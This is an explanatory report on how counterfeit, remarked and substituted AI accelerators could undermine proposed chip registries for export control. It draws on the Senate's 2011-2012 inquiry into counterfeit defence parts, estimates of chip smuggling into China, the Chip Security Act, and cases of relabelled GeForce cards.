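# Counterfeit, Remarked and Cross-Flashed Accelerators as Threats to Chip Registries

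## What identifies an accelerator and what a chip registry records

A chip registry is a database of AI accelerators, the processors that do the parallel arithmetic behind modern AI. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, sell nearly all of those on the open market. Each registry entry covers one physical chip and records its model (such as Nvidia's H100 or H20), who holds it and where. Training a large AI system takes thousands of these chips, so a registry shows roughly who could train one. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators to China, and it can enforce those restrictions only if it can find out where chips end up.

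All of this depends on the physical object being the chip that its registry entry describes. The electronics trade has a long history of misrepresented parts. A remarked part has had its original marking removed and replaced to make it look newer or better. A cross-flashed card runs firmware that the manufacturer wrote for a different card. "Counterfeit" covers both of these and other fakes, including empty packages with convincing labels. Fraudsters developed these methods to cheat buyers, but a registry gives other people a reason to use them, which is to hide that a registered chip is gone.

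### From the wafer to the rack

Nvidia designs the H100, and TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. TSMC then mounts the die and its memory on a carrier called the package. The die design is the chip's most basic identity, but it does not determine the model. Nvidia uses the same die design for the H100, the H200 and, by most accounts, the H20, a slower model made to comply with export limits. Models that share a die design differ in their memory and in their fuses, which are one-time settings that the manufacturer burns into the silicon. Large dies rarely come out flawless, so the manufacturer tests each one and burns fuses to switch off the blocks that fail. It can also switch off working blocks to make a lesser product. The full H100 die has 144 processing blocks, and the standard server module ships with 132 enabled.

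Fuses also hold a number unique to the die and, on recent data-centre GPUs, a secret key. The chip can use this key to sign a statement about its identity and firmware, a process called attestation. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* how attestation can support a location check. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip responds with its authenticated identity. The key is the strongest identifier an accelerator has, but Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access could potentially extract it. They propose to recognise each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

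The packaging plant engraves a code on the finished part, which on Nvidia chips typically gives the die design, a variant number and a revision. A heat sink then covers the code, so few people outside the factory see it. An assembler mounts the package on a card or module and gives the assembled unit a serial number, which is printed on a label and stored in a small memory on the board, where Nvidia's management software can read it. The software also reports a second unique number, for the GPU, that appears on no label. Someone scanning labels and an administrator logged in remotely may therefore be checking different numbers, and confirming that the two belong together requires the manufacturer's records.

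When the server starts, the card reports its device ID, the number the driver uses to recognise the model. The card's firmware, the vBIOS, starts the GPU and sets its name, clocks and power limits. Thousands of cards share the same device ID and vBIOS, so neither identifies the individual chip in the slot.

The outermost layers of identification are the box labels and invoices that server makers, distributors and resellers each add. A chip may also make more than one trip for testing before it reaches a customer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the American nonprofit C4ADS traced some Nvidia chips from Taiwan to Vietnam, where chip testing is a plausible pretext for the journey, and then on to Hong Kong. Some high-value shipments in its data had no figures for cost, insurance, weight or freight, and their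 declared import values were round numbers.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who can read it | How hard it is to change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Die design | The chip designer | Anyone can see its size with the heat sink off; its layout takes a laboratory | Not practicable after manufacture |
| Fuses | The manufacturer, during testing | The manufacturer in full, software in part; the secret key should never leave the chip | Very hard; a fuse burns once |
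| Package marking | The packaging plant | Anyone who takes off the heat sink | Within reach of a workshop |
| Card serial number | The card or module assembler | Anyone from the label; an administrator from the stored copy | Easy on the label, harder in the stored copy |
| Device ID | The manufacturer, through the chip's settings | Any computer with the card installed | Varies with the generation of card |
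| vBIOS | The manufacturer, which signs it on recent cards | An administrator of the machine | Hard to write from scratch; swapping in another card's genuine firmware is easier |
| Box label | Server maker, distributor or reseller | Anyone who handles the box | Trivial |
| Invoice | Each seller in turn | Buyer, seller, customs, banks | Trivial |

Chip registries are hard to check against physical chips because the identifiers that resist tampering are inside the chip, where almost nobody except the manufacturer or a laboratory can read them. Customs officers and warehouse staff rely on outer labels, which anyone with a printer can replace. Attestation is the only identifier that is both built into the silicon and readable from outside, but it works only on a chip with power, a connection and a cooperative host.

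### Four operations

Whatever its legal form, a registry has to do four things: enter a chip, transfer it, inspect it and retire it.

The natural time to register a chip is at manufacture, when the maker can send the registry its identifier and model name together. Very few companies would have to comply, but keeping count of the chips would still take work. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the older method, in which employees watched a production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. That method was expensive and open to abuse, and it does not scale easily to millions of chips. Accelerators that left the factory before the registry opened are a worse problem, because their holders must enter them and the registry has to start with the information those holders provide.

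A transfer changes who holds a chip or where it is. A sound rule would require the buyer to confirm each transfer, because a seller could otherwise claim to have passed on chips it had kept. The registry must also know who the buyer really is, even when the purchase goes through a shell company. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that an accelerator may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each transaction creates an opportunity for smuggling. Resellers are unlikely to unpack and install every server to get a signature from each chip. In practice, a transfer moves a serial number from one account to another without a check that the right chip went with it.

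Inspection compares the object with its entry, and it is the only one of the four that can discover a false entry. *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 CSET report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, reviews physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. It judges whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and ping-based location verification met all these criteria. Pinging times a signal from the chip to trusted servers and back to estimate how far away the chip can be. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspection never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pinging. The report is about where a chip is, however, and an inspection may or may not also check what the object is and whether it matches its entry.

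Retirement closes a chip's registry entry when the chip breaks, or when its owner loses it or has it destroyed. If nobody retires a failed card, its genuine serial number stays active in the registry with no working chip attached. Chips reported lost in a large batch may have been diverted.

### The proposals

Before the 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis outlined a US chip registry in a report, and posted a summary on the forum LessWrong. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, would require makers to register high-end chips and owners to report transfers. Registration looks simple to administer. Nvidia and AMD held over 95% of the market for high-end AI chips by the group's count, so BIS could work with two or three companies. Tracking transfers is much harder. US law has precedents for making US firms report transfers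 of defence goods, but none for policing a sale between two foreign organisations. The US would have to extend its Foreign Direct Product Rules, which apply US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, and the group expected allies to object.

Convergence Analysis was pessimistic about linking registry records to physical chips. It found on-chip security features difficult to implement and likely to be bypassable, and did not expect the government to require them. It still predicted that a globally enforced registry would immediately reduce smuggling. That prediction may well be right about careless smugglers, but it is much less persuasive about organised ones, because without the hardware features the registry holds only declared numbers.

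Other advocates would give the register to an international non-profit body and make its contents public by default. They want identifiers that are hard to remove, hard to forge and readable by software, ideally a secret key in a protected part of the die itself, because anyone could move a separate security chip to another board. To keep owners honest, they suggest a refundable deposit of perhaps 5% of the chip's price, which the current owner would earn back over five years and partly forfeit if a random check found the record wrong. They would start with existing serial numbers rather than wait for better identifiers. Both registries would therefore begin with weak identifiers, though these advocates hope to replace them.

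IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours delay-based location checks, mainly pinging, because they are harder to spoof than GPS, and recommends combining them with a centralised chip registry. Pinging requires a list of where each chip should be, and confirming that list requires something better than a label.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

No country is known to run a general, mandatory register of AI accelerators, though several governments keep partial records. The US Commerce Department holds export licences, which record permissions rather than chips. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* covers approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, with no clear account of how many chips then shipped. A new BIS rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia,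 Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It exempts buyers with a US headquarters or parent company if the exporter files monthly reports. Under the rule, foreign data centres are expected to screen their customers. Nothing in the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the rule, *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), amounts to a chip-by-chip register.

Malaysia has gone a little further on its own, requiring permits since July 2025 for high-performance AI chips of US origin that enter or leave the country (Wong, *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*). In November 2026 its trade minister said that the country's data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

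The Chip Security Act is the measure closest to creating a register in the United States. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence authorisation bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent it needed, agreed to keep it in the two chambers' negotiated final text. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* attributes this to people familiar with the talks, who said the act had undergone minimal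 changes. Congress still had to pass the package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

What would the act accept as proof? An August 2025 draft, Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, shows the sponsors' thinking, though the wording now in the defence package may differ. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips before anyone exports them or moves them within a foreign country. The draft lists four kinds:

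- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic certifications by a company with US headquarters that it still controls and can account for all the chips;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted server;
- any other mechanism that Commerce finds can establish location with significant confidence.

The bill says it must not be read as requiring location hardware, kill switches or geofencing. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points out that on-site audits protect offline installations and that companies, rather than the government, supply the proof.

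All four kinds of mechanism address location. The draft does not say what an auditor must examine, so a count of serial numbers might be enough. It requires licence holders to report credible information that someone has moved a chip, passed it to another user or tampered with its security mechanism, including by falsification. It also says that Commerce "may" keep a record of the location and current end user of each covered chip, which would amount to a registry. The drafters had not settled what this record would contain, and the text still includes their bracketed query: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

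Eastland describes the version in the defence package as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If that is accurate, the law would allow a kind of tool that the CSET team judged not secure enough. Nvidia and others in an industry group had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. In the week of Scott's decision, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud customers to install Fleet Intelligence, its own tracking software.

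### How many chips have gone missing

The usual measure of the problem is the number of accelerators smuggled into China. Tavenner's introduction to the CSET findings puts it at over 450,000 in 2024 and 2025, citing "one estimate" without naming it. The most likely source is *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, which gives a median of 466,000 chips for those two years and a 90% interval from 211,000 to 1,086,000. Another possible source is the estimate of 452,000 by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, but it counts H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power in which one newer chip can count for more than two. Zakaria's estimate in actual chips was 378,000.

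Epoch AI estimated the AI computing power smuggled into China in two ways. The first method added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of vendors in China by the volume each might handle. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively, and the combined estimate was 660,000, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

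The three published figures are not independent, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Epoch AI borrowed much of the resale model from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Zakaria built on the same work. Two documented cases account for about nine tenths of the listed total of some 282,000 H100-equivalents: the servers that employees of the American server maker Supermicro allegedly diverted, and the chips apparently missing from the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is ever discovered. Epoch AI puts it between 10% and 80% in its main text and between 10% and 60% in a footnote, with a median near 25% in both, and bases that guess partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

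Customs data provide a check that does not rely on any of these assumptions. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Taken together, the evidence reasonably suggests hundreds of thousands of chips, with 450,000 as the middle of a wide range.

The Megaspeed figure also shows what a registry would do, which is compare recorded chips with a physical count. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The 50,000 is the difference. On this account, the comparison exposed the gap because nobody had filled the racks with anything else.

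### Two ways for an entry to be false

In one kind of failure, the registry entry is in order but the chip is missing or another object has taken its place. The real chip has gone to a forbidden buyer, and its former holder still needs to pass inspection. This has already happened with paper records. In written testimony to the House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen cited a December 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that smuggling networks facing an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers in a warehouse, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. The substitute may be a dummy, which does not work at all, or an overstated part, which is a working card of a lesser model presented as the registered one.

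The other failure happens earlier, when a controlled chip enters the registry as something else or never enters it. The faker needs the chip to look less capable than it is. The 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act covers only chips that are marketed for AI data centres and fall in certain export-control classes, which are defined largely by performance. A chip that passes as a slower model would escape the bill's requirements, and no later audit would look for it. Sellers of fake electronics have strong reasons to overstate their goods and almost none to understate them, so the history of counterfeiting is a much better guide to the first failure than to this one.

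## How remarked chips entered US defence supply chains

The best public record of fake chips reaching professional buyers comes from a Senate investigation into counterfeit electronic parts in the Pentagon's supply chain. The Senate Armed Services Committee announced the investigation in March 2011, and its Democratic chairman, Carl Levin, and senior Republican, John McCain, ran it together. The committee held a hearing that November and published the transcript as *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012). It issued its final report, *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012), in May 2012.

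Most of the parts were components such as transistors and memory chips, which are far simpler and cheaper than AI accelerators. The contractors who bought them were victims and had every reason to want genuine parts, whereas the holder of a registered accelerator may be the person who swapped it. The cases are still relevant to registries because they show that a chip's marking is poor evidence of what the chip is after a few resales.

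The Pentagon bought chips from independent distributors because its weapons stay in service long after their components go out of production. A manufacturer may produce a chip for 18 months, while the aircraft that uses it may fly for 18 years or longer. Once production ends, a contractor who needs a spare often has to go to these distributors, who trade in surplus stock without the manufacturer's authorisation and buy much of it from one another. Buyers of controlled accelerators in China end up in a similar market because the manufacturer is not allowed to sell to them.

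### From scrap board to new part

The raw material is electronic waste, much of it from the United States. Thomas Sharpe, vice president of SMT Corporation, an American company that tests and supplies obsolete components for defence firms, told the committee that in July 2008 he saw scrap circuit boards heaped outside buildings in Shantou, a city in China's Guangdong province. Workers took the components off the boards, sometimes by burning, then washed them in a river, dried them on the bank and sorted them on the pavement.

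Next, a workshop sands the top of each package to remove the part number, the manufacturing date code and any mark of quality or speed. Sanding leaves scratches, so the workshop may recoat the top, a step known as blacktopping. It then prints or etches a new marking. The parts go on sale as new, either in the electronics markets of nearby Shenzhen or online.

Remarking leaves the die unchanged but gives the chip a false label, which can claim a later date, a higher speed or a tolerance for more extreme temperatures. McCain read out a *BusinessWeek* article in which Lu Weilong, a dealer in the Shantou area, admitted that his employees sanded ordinary commercial chips and relabelled them as military ones. A registry entry based on the new label would overstate the part. Sellers have since misrepresented graphics chips in much the same way.

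Sharpe's interpreter told him that 30 to 40 percent of the parts sold through brokers in the Shenzhen market were counterfeit. The interpreter said local manufacturers knowingly bought them because they cost 70 percent less than authentic parts, and accepted that up to 15 percent might not work. These are one man's estimates, given during a one-day tour, so the exact figures are unreliable. They are consistent with other evidence that most remarked parts work, at least at first.

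The workshops also adapted to inspections. SMT reported three new techniques between August 2009 and November 2011, and Sharpe believed that counterfeiters had designed them to defeat the checks then in use. One was a coating that survived acetone, the solvent inspectors used to wipe off false surfaces. Sharpe's company sells testing, so he had an interest in saying that fakes were getting better. Vivek Kamath, who ran supply chain operations at the defence contractor Raytheon, had no such interest, but he told the committee that by the time his company had worked out how to test for a fake, the counterfeiters had found a way round the test.

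### Six kinds of counterfeit

Engineers usually sort counterfeit parts into six classes, one of which is remarking. A part can belong to several classes, and the Shantou parts were typically both recycled and remarked.

| Class | What it is | What it could do to a registry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recycled | A used part that someone cleans up and sells as new | Bring a retired chip back under a new entry |
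| Remarked | A part with a false model, grade or date on it | Put the wrong model behind an entry |
| Overproduced | A genuine design that a contract factory makes beyond the order and sells on its own account | Create working chips that have no entry |
| Defective | A part that failed the manufacturer's tests and left the factory anyway | Supply a genuine-looking object that does not work |
| Cloned | An unauthorised copy of the design | Put an imitation behind an entry; very hard for a leading accelerator |
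| Falsely documented | A part with forged certificates, invoices or test results | Support any of the other five |

Official definitions of a counterfeit depend on misrepresentation rather than on who made the silicon. The committee counted used parts sold as new as counterfeits, even though the original manufacturer had made them. The Pentagon's guidance of March 2012, quoted in ERAI's *DOD Implementation Section 818 NDAA Fiscal Year 2012* (2012), covers any unauthorised copy or substitute that someone other than the lawful source has marked or altered and passed off as authorised. A definition this broad also suits a chip registry, because a genuine Nvidia die in the wrong package would invalidate an entry just as a copy would.

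### What the 1,800 cases measure

Committee staff asked some large defence contractors, and some of the firms that test parts for them, to identify the suspected counterfeits they had found in 2009 and 2010. The companies reported about 1,800 cases covering more than a million parts. The parts came from more than 650 suppliers, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2012). Staff then traced just over 100 of the cases back from seller to seller, and more than 70 percent of the suspect parts led to China. Britain and Canada came next, and the committee found companies in both countries reselling parts from China. Staff could mostly trace the parts no further than a Chinese company's name, because the Chinese government refused to let the investigators into the mainland.

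The 1,800 cases are a count of detections, and they can't be converted to a rate without knowing how many parts the same companies bought and examined, which the count doesn't include. Levin described the companies as "just a slice" of the defence industry. The committee also found wide differences in how they tested. Some exposed parts to harsh solvents or opened samples to look at the die, while others accepted parts after checking only that they worked. A careful company could therefore report more cases than a careless one with worse stock. The 70 percent figure covers only the cases that staff chose to trace, and it may not hold for the rest, since nothing suggests that they chose cases at random.

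An earlier survey has the same limits. In January 2010 BIS, the export-control bureau, reported that 387 companies and organisations in the defence supply chain had detected 3,868 counterfeit incidents in 2005 and 9,356 in 2008. Counterfeiting may have grown that fast, or companies may have started looking harder. The only rate given at the hearing came from Brian Toohey, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers. He said that up to 15 percent of the Pentagon's spare and replacement parts were counterfeit, citing unnamed experts in the *BusinessWeek* article. With no method behind it, the figure is weak evidence.

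The figures on reporting are more reliable. The Pentagon runs a database, the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), where companies can warn one another about bad parts. *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012), from the aviation news outlet AIN, compares the 1,800 cases with the 271 reports of suspect counterfeits that GIDEP received in the same two years. Even if every report concerned a different case, about 85 percent of the cases never reached the database.

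### One lot of transistors

The clearest of the traced cases concerns the SH-60B, a Navy helicopter used against submarines and surface ships. Its crew aims Hellfire missiles with an infrared night-vision unit that contains an electromagnetic interference filter. In September 2011 Raytheon told the Navy that the filters in three of these units held suspect transistors. Raytheon had learned this from the committee, whose staff had traced the transistors' successive owners.

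| Owner | How it got the transistors | What it did with them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huajie Electronics, Shenzhen | Unknown | Sold them to Pivotal |
| Pivotal Electronics, UK | Bought them from Huajie | Sold them to E-Warehouse |
| E-Warehouse, California | Bought them from Pivotal | Sold them to Thomson Broadcast in April 2008 |
| Thomson Broadcast, Massachusetts | Bought them from E-Warehouse | Sent them away as electronic scrap, in a 72-pound mixed lot |
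| Technology Conservation Group (TCG), a recycler and distributor | Received them as scrap | Sold them as new in July 2010 |
| Texas Spectrum Electronics, Texas | Bought them from TCG | Built them into filters for Raytheon |
| Raytheon | Bought the filters | Built them into three night-vision units for the Navy |

Thomson Broadcast had written the transistors off. TCG found them in what looked like the original packaging and sold them as new and unused. This is equivalent to one registry holder retiring the parts and the next registering them as new, with only the packaging as evidence of what they were. Their earlier history was not secret. The committee followed the supply chain back and got a supplier's name at each step as far as Huajie, which neither Raytheon nor the Pentagon had known about until then.

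TCG later offered more transistors from the same lot to two other customers. Both rejected them because of their condition, and a laboratory hired by one of them told TCG that the parts were suspect counterfeits. TCG did not tell Texas Spectrum. In October 2011 Fairchild Semiconductor, whose name was on the transistors, told the committee it believed they were not Fairchild devices. A shared registry could have alerted every holder of the lot to the laboratory's finding. It would not have stopped the original sale if it had accepted the packaging as proof of authenticity, as TCG did.

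### Found late, reported later

Two of the committee's cases were discovered after parts failed. In one, L-3 Display Systems made the cockpit screens that show engine status, fuel and warnings to pilots of the C-27J, an Air Force transport aircraft. In November 2010 the company noticed that the failure rate of a memory chip in those screens had risen from 8.5 to 27 percent. The same part had already failed on an aircraft in service that June. A laboratory found several abnormalities, including a blacktopped surface, but by then L-3 had put chips from the same lot into more than 500 display units for four types of military aircraft.

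L-3 had bought the chips from a California distributor, which had bought them from Hong Dark Electronic Trade in Shenzhen. The Chinese supplier had chosen 18 chips and sent them for testing, which found them authentic. It then sold more than 10,000 others, which L-3 could accept without further tests under its rules at the time. Levin described a refinement of this trick called sprinkling. Buyers often test components from the beginning, middle and end of a reel, so a counterfeiter splices genuine parts into those places. The person who chooses the sample largely decides the result, whether that person is a chip supplier or a data centre manager who offers an inspector a convenient rack.

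At the hearing, the committee knew of more than 28,000 parts from Hong Dark that had gone to L-3's divisions in 2009 and 2010. At least 14,000 of them were suspect, and nobody had established whether the rest were genuine. In its final account, the committee reported that the Air Force had attributed about 84,000 suspect parts in the defence supply chain to Hong Dark.

The second case began in December 2009, when an ice-detection module failed on Boeing's flight line. The module belonged to a P-8A Poseidon, the Navy's submarine-hunting version of the Boeing 737. A chip had fallen out of its socket and was rattling inside the module. It carried the brand of Xilinx, an American chipmaker that had stopped producing that model. BAE Systems, which made the module, examined other chips from the same lot and concluded that they were used parts that someone had probably sanded and remarked. Some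 had bent leads, and parts that should have been identical differed in size. BAE had paid Tandex Test Labs to find the chips and screen them for signs of counterfeiting. Tandex screened the first 50 and shipped the other 250 or so without inspecting them.

In both cases, companies were slow to pass on the news. BAE told Boeing in January 2010 that the parts were unacceptable, but Boeing did not tell the Navy until August 2011, after the committee had started asking questions. Seven modules with suspect chips had gone into commercial 737s, according to AIN. L-3 Display Systems warned its customer soon after the discovery. Another L-3 division, which held the main contract with the Air Force, did not notify the Air Force until September 2011, one day before committee staff were due to meet the officials in charge of the aircraft. The division said it had learned of the problem through the committee.

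Boeing and L-3 engineers argued for taking such parts less seriously. A Boeing engineer told the committee that many used parts are about as reliable as new ones, and L-3's chief engineer on the C-27J said the company's system tests would show whether a part worked. Xilinx disagreed, because heat from removing a chip from its old board can cause damage that stays hidden for an unpredictable time. Reliability matters for an aircraft but has little bearing on a registry's accuracy, since a reliable chip of the wrong model still makes the entry false.

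The way these fakes came to light should worry a registry designer more than the delays. An aircraft uses its components, so someone eventually notices a bad one. A dummy accelerator in a warehouse does no work, so no failure will expose it. Even a working card of a lesser model might go unnoticed in a rack for years if its holder never meant to use it for much.

### Numbers that nobody had issued

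To find out what an ordinary buyer would receive, the committee also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, to buy electronic parts online. GAO invented a company, with a fictitious owner, staff and website, and applied to three internet parts-trading platforms. Two admitted it without contacting the business references it gave. According to GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), 396 vendors responded to its requests for quotes, 334 of them in China. GAO made 16 purchases, each time choosing the first vendor among the cheapest that had provided enough information for GAO to pay.

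| What GAO asked for | Purchases | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real part numbers for rare or obsolete parts | 7 | All suspect counterfeits |
| Real part numbers with a date after production had ended | 5 | All suspect counterfeits |
| Part numbers that no manufacturer had ever used | 4 | Vendors supplied all four |

All 16 parts came from vendors in China. An independent laboratory can at most call a part "suspect", because only the manufacturer can declare it counterfeit. The laboratory used solvents, X-rays and microscopes, and some of its findings leave little doubt. On one chip, a solvent exposed another company's name and a different part number under the surface. In another purchase, the dies carried the marking of a competitor of the supposed manufacturer. Some chips bore a 2007 date code, although the manufacturer had last shipped that part in 2003.

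GAO warned against treating its sixteen-out-of-sixteen result as a measure of the market. The sample was tiny, most of the parts were hard to find, and choosing among the lowest bids would tend to favour fakes. The laboratory, SMT, was Sharpe's employer and sells verified parts, so it profits from distrust of unverified ones. However, manufacturers independently confirmed that several of the dates were impossible.

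The four purchases in the last row matter most for registries, and no laboratory testing was needed to show that the parts were bogus. The committee had made up three part numbers by altering the portion of a real part number that indicates performance. One was for a real type of voltage regulator, but with specifications that no such regulator had. The Pentagon's supply agency had no record of the numbers, and the manufacturers GAO consulted had never produced such parts. Forty vendors, all in China, offered to supply them anyway. GAO bought four parts from four of the vendors, and Richard Hillman, who led the investigation, described such parts in his testimony as "stamped with nonexistent part numbers". GAO then invented a part number not based on any real part, and one vendor offered to supply that too.

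GAO raised the possibility that some of the vendors may have ignored the altered digits and sent the closest part they had. Even so, markings are unreliable evidence, because a seller who marks parts to order can supply any number the buyer requests. In a fraud against a registry, the buyer knows which number to request because it is in the registry entry.

A registry can easily catch an invented serial number by checking it against the manufacturer's list, but a number copied from a genuine chip will be on that list. Inspectors would notice the duplicate if they examined both objects. If the genuine chip is already in China, though, they will see only the copy.

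### Section 818

Levin and McCain did not wait for their final report. After the hearing they proposed an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, and President Obama signed a revised version into law on 31 December 2011 as section 818. Under the text that WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, reproduces in its collection of national laws, the Pentagon had to write regulations with these main elements:

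- Contractors must, whenever possible, buy parts from the original manufacturer, its authorised dealers or suppliers who buy only from those two. For parts no longer in production or in stock, they must use "trusted suppliers".
- Parts from any other source require notice to the Pentagon, as well as inspection, testing and authentication.
- Contractors bear the cost of counterfeit parts and of replacing them. In one earlier case taxpayers had paid nearly $2.7 million to remove suspect memory devices from the mission computers of a missile-defence system.
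- Anyone in the supply chain who has reason to suspect a counterfeit must report it in writing within 60 days, to the authorities and to GIDEP. A contractor who made a reasonable effort to check the part first cannot face a civil suit for reporting it.

The act also raised the maximum penalty for an individual's first offence of knowingly trafficking in counterfeit military goods to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine. Congress has since amended the section. Wifcon's *Contractor Responsibilities in Regulations Relating to Detection and Avoidance* reproduces a new version of the cost rule from the following year's defence bill, and its *Amendments Related to Detection and Avoidance of Counterfeit Electronic Parts* shows a later change that replaced the "trusted suppliers" heading with one about suppliers that meet anti-counterfeiting requirements.

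The law therefore relies first on provenance and uses testing as a fallback. A registry should do the same, because a later holder who enters a chip is in about the same position as TCG was. The other rules suit a registry less well. A contractor who finds a fake has lost money and can recover it from a supplier, so making him responsible gives him a reason to look. A registry holder who has put dummies in his own racks has no such reason, and a 60-day deadline for reporting himself will not create one. The refundable deposit that some registry advocates propose would come closer to doing so.

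Section 818 also addressed a dispute between chipmakers and customs over photographs of suspect chips. Before 2008, customs officers who suspected a shipment contained counterfeits sent a photograph of a chip to the company whose trademark it bore. The company checked the codes on the chip's surface, which usually give the part, lot, date and place of manufacture, against its confidential database. Toohey's association said this settled almost 85 percent of the queries very quickly. In 2008 customs began blacking out everything except the trademark for fear of disclosing trade secrets, and the association said seizures then fell. Section 818 allowed officers to share unredacted photographs and samples again, but only until Congress passed a planned customs law.

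The 85 percent figure comes from an industry lobby, but it is the best evidence from the inquiry that a manufacturer's records can make a surface marking somewhat useful. The records help only if the manufacturer is willing to check them. Sharpe said that chipmakers sometimes refused to help independent distributors authenticate parts. When McCain asked Toohey whether he agreed, Toohey praised his industry's history of cooperation and did not answer directly.

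### The counts since

No later inquiry has matched the Senate's in scale. The closest thing to a running count comes from ERAI, an American company that collects reports of suspect and substandard electronic parts from distributors, laboratories and manufacturers.

| Year | Parts reported to ERAI |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | 768 |
| 2023 | 786 |
| 2024 | 1,055 |
| 2025 | 748 |

The 2024 figure, the highest since 2015 according to Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report*, was high largely because of a single batch of 248 parts that the US government reported that May. Without that batch, the fall in 2025 would be about 7 percent instead of 29, according to Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report*. Excluding the batch, the number has barely changed in four years. ERAI's total is not comparable with the Senate's much larger figure of a million, because ERAI appears to count a reported part once however many units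 the shipment held. About 69 percent of the 2025 reports were of suspect counterfeits, and the rest were of parts that had only failed to meet their specifications.

Two of the 2025 findings matter for registries. First, 24 percent of the suspect counterfeits had passed electrical tests, while 12 percent had failed them. Akhoundov thinks the true share of passes is higher, because people who report a bad part often leave out the tests it passed. An inspector who checks only that a chip works would miss most fakes of this kind. Second, 36 percent of the reported parts were still in production. Obsolete parts made up 60 percent, but counterfeiters don't only target parts that are scarce because of their age.

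Global chip sales rose by more than 25 percent in 2025, with high-end AI components accounting for about 35 percent of the growth, but ERAI's count of reported bad parts did not rise with them. Akhoundov suggests, as one possible explanation, that AI components are harder to counterfeit because of their complexity and the regulations around them. This is plausible for clones but much weaker for remarked, recycled and dummy parts, which do not require copying the silicon.

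Reports may also be missing because of who submits them. Independent distributors and test laboratories submitted 80 percent of the 2025 reports, and equipment manufacturers less than 1 percent. A buyer in China who receives something other than the H100 they bought from a smuggler is unlikely to report it to an American database. Supermicro appeared for the first time among the brands on reported parts, although ERAI's list doesn't name the products.

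## Graphics cards sold with the wrong chip inside

Most public evidence about remarked GPUs comes from repair technicians who post videos of their work online. Most of the fakes they show imitate the GeForce RTX 4090, which Nvidia launched in 2022 as its top gaming card. A real 4090 has an AD102 die and 24 gigabytes of fast GDDR6X memory. Many of the fakes instead have a GA102, the die from the best cards of the previous generation (the RTX 3080, 3080 Ti, 3090 and 3090 Ti). The forger polishes the old engraving off the die, etches "AD102" in its place and solders the chip to a real RTX 4090 board or one that matches it.

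### Why this pair of dies

The RTX 3080 Ti and RTX 4090 dies measure 628 and 608 square millimetres, according to TweakTown's *There's a new GeForce RTX 4090 scam*. The difference is about 3 percent, too small to notice by eye. The other reason usually given for the swap, including in Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* and by TechSpot, is that the chips are pin-compatible, meaning that the contacts under one package match those under the other.

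Other sources doubt that the swap could produce a working card. The Chinese-language site UNIKO's Hardware points out that the two generations need different circuits on the board, and heise's *Almost perfect forgery* says the older GPU is wired differently. Both sides may be partly right, since the contacts can line up well enough for a forger to solder the chip in place even if the card then doesn't work.

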